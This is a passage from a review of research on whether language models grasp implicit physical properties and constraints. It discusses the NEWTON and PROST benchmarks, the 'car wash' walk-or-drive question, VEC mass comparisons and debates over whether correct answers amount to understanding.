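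The answer key for the robot scenario is probably flawed. If the program follows the listed attributes, the correct answer among the invented options is the rubber ball. That makes some sense because a ball might bounce out of the bin, but most people would first rescue the wine glass, the teacup or the light bulb. A model that chooses by fragility has three reasonable answers, all of which would be marked wrong. This could explain why GPT-4 scored lower here than three much weaker models in the table.

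### Training on explicit questions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training on explicit questions helps with implicit ones. They started with BERT, an older and much smaller language model already trained on SWAG, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations. They trained it further on 5,000, 10,000 or 40,000 of the explicit four-choice questions. Its accuracy on the implicit track rose with the amount of training.

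The result shows that training on one kind of question can raise scores on another kind with different wording. BERT may not have learned anything about objects outside the benchmark, though, because both tracks draw on the same 2,800 ratings. With four objects per question, 40,000 questions use each rating about 57 times on average, so BERT could have memorised which objects the annotators called sharp.

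BERT may also have learned to pick the odd one out. That pattern holds in both tracks, so it would raise scores on the scenarios even if BERT didn't understand them. This could be checked by training BERT without any sharpness questions and then testing it on the play table scenario. Any improvement would have to come from the pattern or from what BERT already knew. Leaving some objects out of training would show whether the effect extends to objects whose ratings BERT has not seen.

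### The car wash question

Unlike NEWTON's scenarios, a question that spread on social media in February 2026 mentions a detail that points strongly to a wrong answer. Someone wants to wash their car and asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. The missing fact is about where an object must be rather than a physical attribute such as softness, but the question is implicit in the same sense as NEWTON's scenarios because the model has to supply the fact that decides the answer.

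In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the car wash question to models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose walking. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five were right every time and 33 were wrong every time. Some right answers came with wrong reasons. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy.

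Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, ran a more controlled study on seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. They used three errands: washing a car 100 metres away, filling the tank 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. Each errand had six wordings, which made 18 prompts per model. The researchers compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word after the prompt, without letting the models write a reply.

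Six of the seven models preferred driving on 9 of their 108 prompts combined, and on none of the car wash prompts. Six of those nine were about the flat tyre, where the answer key is doubtful because driving on a flat can damage the wheel. The same paper elsewhere lists doing so as an example of a mistake that ignores a hidden constraint. Without that errand, the six models were right on 3 of 72 prompts. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving on 16 of its 18 prompts.

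The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving to the car wash about equally strongly at every distance. None of the seven models showed that pattern. Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, and its preference grew as the car wash got further away.

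| Model | Coffee shop: first distance at which it prefers driving | Car wash: first distance at which it prefers driving |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

The errand did affect the models' preferences. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B assigned "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive" for coffee, and about 130 times for the car wash. But the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips, so the errand was one more factor alongside distance. GPT-OSS-120B passed because it only weakly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer to driving.

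Even that push may not come from reasoning about where the car is, since words like "car" and "wash" may make "drive" more likely by association, much as "tack" makes "sharp" more likely. The method also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, which can affect the results. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B had to give a reason and was right once in ten tries.

### Questions in pairs

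A model can also get the car wash question right just by favouring driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of short scenarios that differ in one fact, which reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that anyone could carry. The couch scenario resembles an implicit question about weight in NEWTON, except that each scenario is paired with one in which the attribute no longer rules out the tempting answer.

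They tested ten models in July 2026. The table shows how often some of them chose the more cautious option, such as driving, when the hidden constraint applied and when it did not. A perfect model would score 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

| Model | Constraint applies (%) | Constraint does not apply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
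| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| *Human raters* | 96 | 10 |

All ten models were more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there than to miss one that was. NEWTON's implicit track can't detect this kind of error because it has no matching questions with the constraint removed. A model that always recommended the sturdiest object would do well on the backpack question even if it hadn't considered the backpack.

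The ten models chose correctly 92% of the time on average when the obvious means could not do the job, as with the couch, but 73% of the time when an object had to be present, as at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of those car-wash-type questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%. Without prompting, models therefore seem to consider the properties of objects, the subject of NEWTON's questions, more readily than the requirement that an object be present.

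### One model, from 0% to 100%

The prompt can determine whether a model uses facts it has learned. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The car wash in the question was 100 metres away.

| System prompt | Replies that recommended driving (out of 20) |
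|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role, and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| Role, instruction and facts | 19 |
| All of these, and background notes | 20 |

Supplying the facts, including that the car was parked in the user's driveway, helped much less than making the model state the task before answering. With that instruction alone, the model stated the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

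When a reply recommended walking, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. The follow-up strongly hints at the answer without stating it, so a model that did not know a car must be at the car wash would have been unlikely to correct itself.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the short prompt with the instruction to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When the same instruction was inside the 60-line system prompt of an interview-coaching app, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. One reply in the app began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the situation and ended by telling the user to drive.

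Jo blames lines in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", for pushing the model to answer before it reasons. That would fit the reply above, but Jo did not remove the lines one at a time to test this. The long prompt also tells the model to play a job candidate, which could distract it in other ways.

Prompts that fix one question may not fix the general problem. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell paired scenarios apart. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it apply absent constraints about 5 points more often. Jo's short prompt might have the same side effect, but nobody tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require having the car there.

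### When a model notices the problem and carries on

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, suggest that models have the relevant knowledge but that eye-catching details, especially numbers, suppress it. They call this salience bias. Their benchmark has 1,145 requests for plans that cannot work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, and each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. An answer counts as correct only if the model points out the problem and refuses to plan around it.

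Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Scores fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed on them. The benchmark also has no workable requests for comparison, so a model that objected to everything would get a high score.

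To test whether models knew the relevant physical facts, the researchers returned to requests where a model had noticed the problem but helped anyway. They asked four models about the physical fact alone, without the task, and the models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. However, a model that has just mentioned a problem already has some knowledge of it. Requests where a model showed no sign of noticing would be more informative, but the researchers did not retest those. Such requests made up 59.7% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 16.1% where it noticed the problem and complied.

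Professional tasks show a similar difference between stated and unstated requirements. In *PhysDox* (2026), models checked whether plans for measuring people's bodily signals were physically feasible. Experts outscored them by 24.2 points on the most explicit constraints and by 49.6 points on the most implicit ones.

### Progress between model generations

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 trick questions, five in each of 20 categories. GPT-4o scored 39.7% and its successor GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. The Claude models ranged from 74.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 80.3% for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

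The implicit physical constraint category consists of questions like the car wash one and tied for the hardest, with an average score of 40.0%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got none right, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking got 73%. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 7. Differences of this size mean little. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the published totals imply three, so each model gave only 15 replies in the category and a single reply changes the score by almost 7 points.

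GPT-4o scored zero on the BrainBench questions, although the earlier GPT-4 scored 95.7% on NEWTON's backpack scenario. The most likely reason is that the BrainBench questions include a tempting wrong answer and the backpack scenario does not. A model's score on implicit questions therefore depends heavily on what else the question mentions, and GPT-4's 87.7% on NEWTON is weak evidence of how it would have handled a misleading detail.

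There are few results for later models. After the February test, Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* put the car wash question to 50 models, and 36 of the 49 votes were for walking. Opper published one reply in which Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and explained that the car had to be at the car wash. Newer models may have seen this famous question and its answer in training, so less familiar versions are a better test. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

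### Would people get it right?

Tang calls the BrainBench questions trivially easy for people but did not test people on them. Some have debatable answers. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when your boat needs repair. The expected answer is "sail", but a careful person might first ask whether the boat still floats.

Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata put the car wash question to 10,000 people, who saw two buttons and no further context, and 71.5% chose driving. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, only 43% knew it. That figure can't be a measure of what people know about cars. Many respondents probably answered without much thought, and some may have understood the question differently. Asking "Should I walk or drive?" normally implies that both would work, so a helpful listener might assume the car is already at the car wash.

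Most of the models' wrong answers don't assume that the car is already at the wash. According to Wunderlich, they gave the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved as reasons for walking. Saving fuel would be irrelevant if the car were already there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

People who take their time do much better. The raters who checked Li and colleagues' paired scenarios chose the intended action in about 96% of cases where a constraint applied. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings decided which scenarios stayed in the test. The car wash scenario was dropped after it failed the checks again following a rewrite. Those checks also covered how natural the wording was and how confident the raters felt, so the raters may not have disagreed about driving.

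In the car wash failures, the stronger models of 2026 mostly seem to have known the relevant facts but not used them, since a change of prompt or a short follow-up often brought those facts out. The evidence is weaker for the models of 2023. Flan-T5-XL almost always found the sharpest object but rarely removed it from the play table, and nobody tested whether it knew that sharp things are dangerous for children. It may have lacked that fact or simply not used it.

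## Do correct answers show that a model understands the property?

People disagree about what more a model that always correctly picks the thumbtack as the sharpest object would need to count as understanding the word "sharp". Some think the word gets its meaning from experience of sharp things. Others think text can supply enough of the meaning, or that the source doesn't matter as long as the model uses the word correctly.

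Bisk and others argue in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) that understanding requires experience. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues cite them, and take from Bender and Koller (2020) the idea that understanding an utterance means recovering what the speaker meant by it, which requires concepts that match the speaker's. Someone who hears "I dropped my pint glass" can draw on memories of things falling and breaking. Children grab, push and drop objects before they can talk, and attach words to those experiences later. If understanding does require experience, a model could choose the thumbtack every time and have learned only which words go together.

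People who think a model can learn physical properties from text can argue that people write about what they touch, so a model that predicts their text well has to pick up something about which things cut, crack and bend. People also learn physical facts from words. Hardly anyone has touched molten steel, yet everyone knows it is hot. The usual reply is that they have touched other hot things, such as a pan, so "hot" already meant something to them, while a text-only model has no such experience. The two sides disagree about whether a speaker's first few physical words need physical experience to have meaning, and no score on questions about steel would settle that.

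Text also leaves out much of what is obvious, because people rarely mention it. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert, 2023) cites earlier work in which this gap caused models to misjudge the typical colours of objects, and a later study in which the problem largely disappeared in the biggest models. Defenders of text as a source of such knowledge rely on this sort of evidence, since scores rose without any change in the kind of data.

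People who judge understanding by behaviour hold models to the standard they use for each other. They can't inspect a colleague's experience of sharpness, so they watch how the colleague handles knives. On this view, a model understands "sharp" if its answers stay correct across formats, wordings and practical uses. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro compares critics who call a model's success "mere mimicry" with Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the enslaved poet Phillis Wheatley as an imitator. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the phrase, but it doesn't show that any particular model does more than mimic.

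### Comparing weights by sentence probability

*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that text does not teach models enough about physical properties. Its benchmark, VEC, is built partly from measured values. The 654 mass questions compare household objects ranging from a red Lego brick (0.026 pounds) to a drill (2.664 pounds), and the two objects always differ by more than a pound. The 422 temperature questions use differences of more than 10°C. The 1,016 hardness questions use the Mohs scale, which ranks materials by what scratches what. These answers come from published figures, so they don't depend on annotators' opinions as NEWTON's do.

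The researchers put yes/no questions to two older text models, BERT and RoBERTa, which did no better than guessing. For OPT, a series of open models from Meta, they instead wrote two sentences for each comparison, such as "A coin is smaller than a table" and "A coin is larger than a table", and took the one with the higher length-adjusted probability as the model's answer. OPT-175B, the largest model with 175 billion parameters, chose the right material for an object, such as wood rather than glass for a guitar, 85% of the time, but scored 50% on mass.

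| Model | Learned from | Mass (%) | Temperature (%) | Hardness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Text | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.0 |
| OPT-175B | Text | 50.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 |
| CLIP, large version | Images with captions | 73.2 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| BLIP | Images with captions | 83.9 | 75.0 | 56.9 |
| Small text model | Captions only | 50.0 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Small CLIP | The same captions, with images | 67.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 |

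Li and colleagues trained the last two models themselves, at the same size and on the same captions, so that the main difference between them would be the images. They conclude that visual training is vital for physical concepts. BLIP scored 84% on mass without ever handling an object, which is hard to reconcile with the view that understanding the word "heavy" requires handling things. It probably learned what large objects look like, and among household goods size is a fair guide to weight.

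The models' accuracy on mass is suspiciously close to 50%. Random guessing on 654 questions would typically miss 50% by about 2 points, but OPT-175B averaged 50.21% over at least four wordings, with a spread of only 0.24 points, and the smallest OPT scored exactly 50.00% every time. If half the statements are true, a fixed habit would produce this pattern, such as always giving "heavier than" a higher probability than "lighter than". The result therefore shows that a preference for one word outweighed whatever OPT-175B had learned about mass, not that it had learned nothing.

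Li and colleagues scored CLIP and BLIP in a way that avoids this problem. They measured how close "a photo of a drill" and "a photo of a Lego brick" each lay to "a photo of a heavy object" in the model's internal representation, and took the closer one as the model's answer for which object is heavier. Any general lean towards "heavy" applies to both objects and cancels out. They also reported CLIP's results for whichever adjective worked best. Part of the advantage of image-trained models in the table may therefore come from the scoring.

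### The same objects, scored again

Chatterjee and colleagues reused the household mass data to test GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They first removed seven items that make no sense without a picture, among them "Ollie the monkey" and a "big elephant" that must have weighed less than the drill it was compared with. They compared whole sentences, this time swapping the objects instead of the adjective. They also compared how probable "heavy" was after each object's name, and did the same with "light", counting the object less likely to be "light" as heavier.

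| GPT-3 version | Whole sentences (%) | "Heavy" (%) | "Light" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 49.0 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Babbage | 55.0 | 80.9 | 51.3 |
| Curie | 56.6 | 65.1 | 41.5 |
| Davinci | 70.8 | 76.8 | 53.4 |

Babbage, which outsiders estimate has about 1.3 billion parameters, gained 26 points from the change of method alone. A text-only model can evidently do far better than chance on mass. But the scores don't rise steadily with size, the data cover just 49 objects, and the success disappears when "light" replaces "heavy". Anyone who understood weight could use both words. The word's ambiguity may partly explain the failure with "light". When Li and colleagues searched a photo collection for "light-weight", they got light bulbs and pale colours, and a search for "hard" returned difficult study material.

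GPT-4 did better still. Chatterjee and colleagues asked it directly to rank the objects by mass, and its ranking gave the right answer for 84.9% of the pairs, about the same as BLIP. It got 99.1% on both height and size, compared with OPT-175B's 56% on height and 59% on size. The rankings needed repair by hand because GPT-4 left out some items, repeated others and reworded many. GPT-4 also accepts images, so its scores can't show how much a model can learn from text alone.

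Asking a model and comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences can produce different results in other subjects too. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests grammar both ways. In the languages with the most training text, the smallest Gemma 3 base model scored 47 points lower when asked about a sentence's grammar than when the researchers compared sentence probabilities. The difference was 7 points for the version with 27 billion parameters. VEC's flaw was the particular pair of sentences it compared, and if physical knowledge behaves like grammar, OPT-175B would have scored no higher when asked directly.

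Nobody appears to have repeated the temperature and hardness questions on newer models. Hardness is also an odd test of experience. Three volunteers labelled a sample of each task, and they agreed least on hardness, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The sample questions include whether a pearl is softer than glass. Most people have touched both and would still have to look it up, so reading mineral tables helps more with hardness than handling the objects does.

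Cavada and colleagues found that even models that take images as input struggle to estimate density, which requires judging both an object's volume and its material.

### What became of PROST's forecast?

In 2021 Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues predicted that training on even substantially more text was "unlikely to lead to more than marginal improvements" on physical reasoning. Their evidence was reasonable at the time. The general-purpose models they tested averaged 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing, and a T5 model with 48 times the parameters of a smaller one scored only about 6 percentage points higher.

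The largest UnifiedQA model, whose extra training was entirely on text, scored 46.7% on PROST, against 33.3% for the T5 model of the same size. Further training on PIQA lowered UnifiedQA's PROST score, and the PROST researchers suspect that the model had learned PIQA's style more than its physics.

Five years later, Han and colleagues rewrote PROST as pairs of two-option questions, as they did with NEWTON. They kept a task only if a model got both versions right at least 60% of the time (guessing would get both right 25% of the time). They kept PROST, so at least one of their six open-weight models reached 60% on it, and the six averaged 81% over all nine physical tasks. GPT-2, one of the models that did badly on PROST in 2021, still did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. At least four of the six models take only text (two Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2), so pictures can't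 explain the improvement.

The forecast was wrong about scores. Two options are easier than four, and models trained after 2021 may have seen PROST itself, but neither seems enough to explain a gain this large instead of a marginal one. More text was only part of the change, since these models are also far larger and have had instruction tuning, but they still learned only from text.

It is harder to say whether the theory behind the forecast was wrong. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues treated low scores as support for the view that understanding needs experience, but sensibly cautioned that a high score would not guarantee physical reasoning, because a model could train on similar sentences. This means that no PROST score could count against the theory, so the low scores of 2021 don't give it much support either.

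### Defining a word and then misusing it

Meeting the behavioural standard takes more than passing the usual test of understanding, because a model can pass that test and fail at the tasks it is supposed to stand for. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why exams work on people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many conceivable ways, so a small set of well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can rule out those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model can answer the keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

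"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models that could define a concept could also use it, across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had the definition right, they still failed 40% of requests to produce an example under given constraints and 40% of requests to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

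A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes the main objections to the *Potemkin* results. It argues that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either, and that the study has no human score for comparison. The post also argues that the doubling inflates the numbers. It halves all three rates to undo this, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the rate for judging examples. Its writer still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. A lower human failure rate seems likely for rhyme schemes and less certain for game theory, but without a human score this remains a guess.

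None of the 32 concepts is physical, and "sharp" is a much more common word than "Pareto optimality". The closest parallel on physical questions is Flan-T5-XL in 2023, which almost always named the sharpest object but rarely removed it from the play table. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, separates missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge more cleanly by asking about the same fact at three levels that require increasing application. For three Korean models, the share of errors caused by failing to apply a fact rose from 37% at the lowest level to 77% at the highest. When the researchers supplied the fact in the prompt, seven of the eight models scored at least 83% at the middle level, but scores at the highest level still ranged from 63% to 94%.

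Consistency is also an imperfect standard, because a model can be consistently wrong. A model that took "brittle" to mean "crumbly", for example, could consistently judge that wine glasses are not brittle. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a given property and later judge whether it had that property. The more consistent models also reproduced more of a set of medical errors confirmed by physicians. The behavioural standard therefore needs an outside check on correctness, and for softness or smoothness the only check available is what people say.

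### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish performance, how someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Either can exceed the other. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found both cases in the same models. Each model had to work out a rule from coloured grids, apply it to a new grid, and state the rule along with its answer.

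With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, against 73% for people. But the rules the models gave often missed the intended idea. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. When the models saw the grids as pictures, o3's score fell to 6%, yet a substantial share of the models' rules were right. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the answer followed from the stated rule, so the rules are fairly good evidence of how the models reached their answers.

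Scores on explicit questions about objects can also overstate or understate a model's understanding. A model that picks the thumbtack because of the phrase "sharp as a tack" scores higher than its understanding warrants, while Dolly, which lost marks by rambling, may have understood more than its score suggests. NEWTON doesn't collect models' reasons for their answers, so its scores can't distinguish these cases.

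Experiments on models' neurons give some evidence about whether the models only associate words. Han and colleagues found the neurons that mattered most for one physical task and replaced their activity with what it would have been for a question with the opposite answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points on other physical tasks and by 4 on language, formal and social tasks. The models' sentences stayed well formed, but their physical conclusions went wrong. A shared set of neurons would be surprising if each answer came from its own stock phrase. Physical questions also share vocabulary, which could explain the overlap, but GPT-2, which represents the same words, showed no separate grouping for physical reasoning. This suggests that the larger models do something in common across questions about stacking, floating and breaking. Someone who thinks meaning requires experience can accept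 all this and still object that the shared process isn't connected to physical objects.

People also make mistakes when a question's format changes. In a quick poll, more than a quarter of respondents got the car wash question wrong, although careful raters seldom missed similar ones. Song and colleagues list many weaknesses that models share with people, including sensitivity to the order of information and to logically equivalent rephrasings. One inconsistent answer therefore doesn't disprove understanding. The kind and size of the failure matter. A hurried person may misread "least", but it is hard to imagine a person almost never choosing the third object in a list, as T5 did on PROST. Failures like T5's are good evidence that a model lacks a competence, while a difference of a few points between two wordings is compatible with an understanding as imperfect as a person's.

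### What can a gap between two models show?

GPT-4's lead of 12.6 points over Flan-T5-XL on NEWTON's four-choice questions fits every position in this dispute. People who think a model can learn understanding from text would say that GPT-4 learned more because it read more. People who think understanding requires experience would say that both models associate words and GPT-4 does it better. Both models may also have learned much the same about these objects, and the prompt may have suited GPT-4. The lead shows that GPT-4 gave the expected answer more reliably on those questions with that prompt, which is what someone choosing between the models for a similar job needs to know. It doesn't show whether either model understands softness.

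Even a much larger gap in scores doesn't show that a model understands the property. On the implicit questions in *NEWTON* (2023), GPT-4 scored 87.7%, while the average for all the models was 44.5%. A difference that large is hard to attribute to prompt wording, and it makes GPT-4 the obvious choice among these models for a task like packing a backpack. But a rule such as "pick the odd one out" could also raise a score on these questions, and we can't tell from the size of the lead whether GPT-4 used one.

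Gaps within a single model need the same care. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason about other people's beliefs and feelings, subtracts accuracy on questions that require using a mental state from accuracy on questions that ask for it directly:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{acc}_{\text{explicit}} - \text{acc}_{\text{applied}}$$

A gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both or bad at both, so the study reports the two accuracies alongside it. The gap between accuracy on NEWTON's four-choice questions and on its implicit questions is 11.9 points for Flan-T5-XL, −0.6 for UnifiedQA and −9.0 for GPT-4. UnifiedQA has the gap closest to zero, but it got nearly half of each kind of question wrong.
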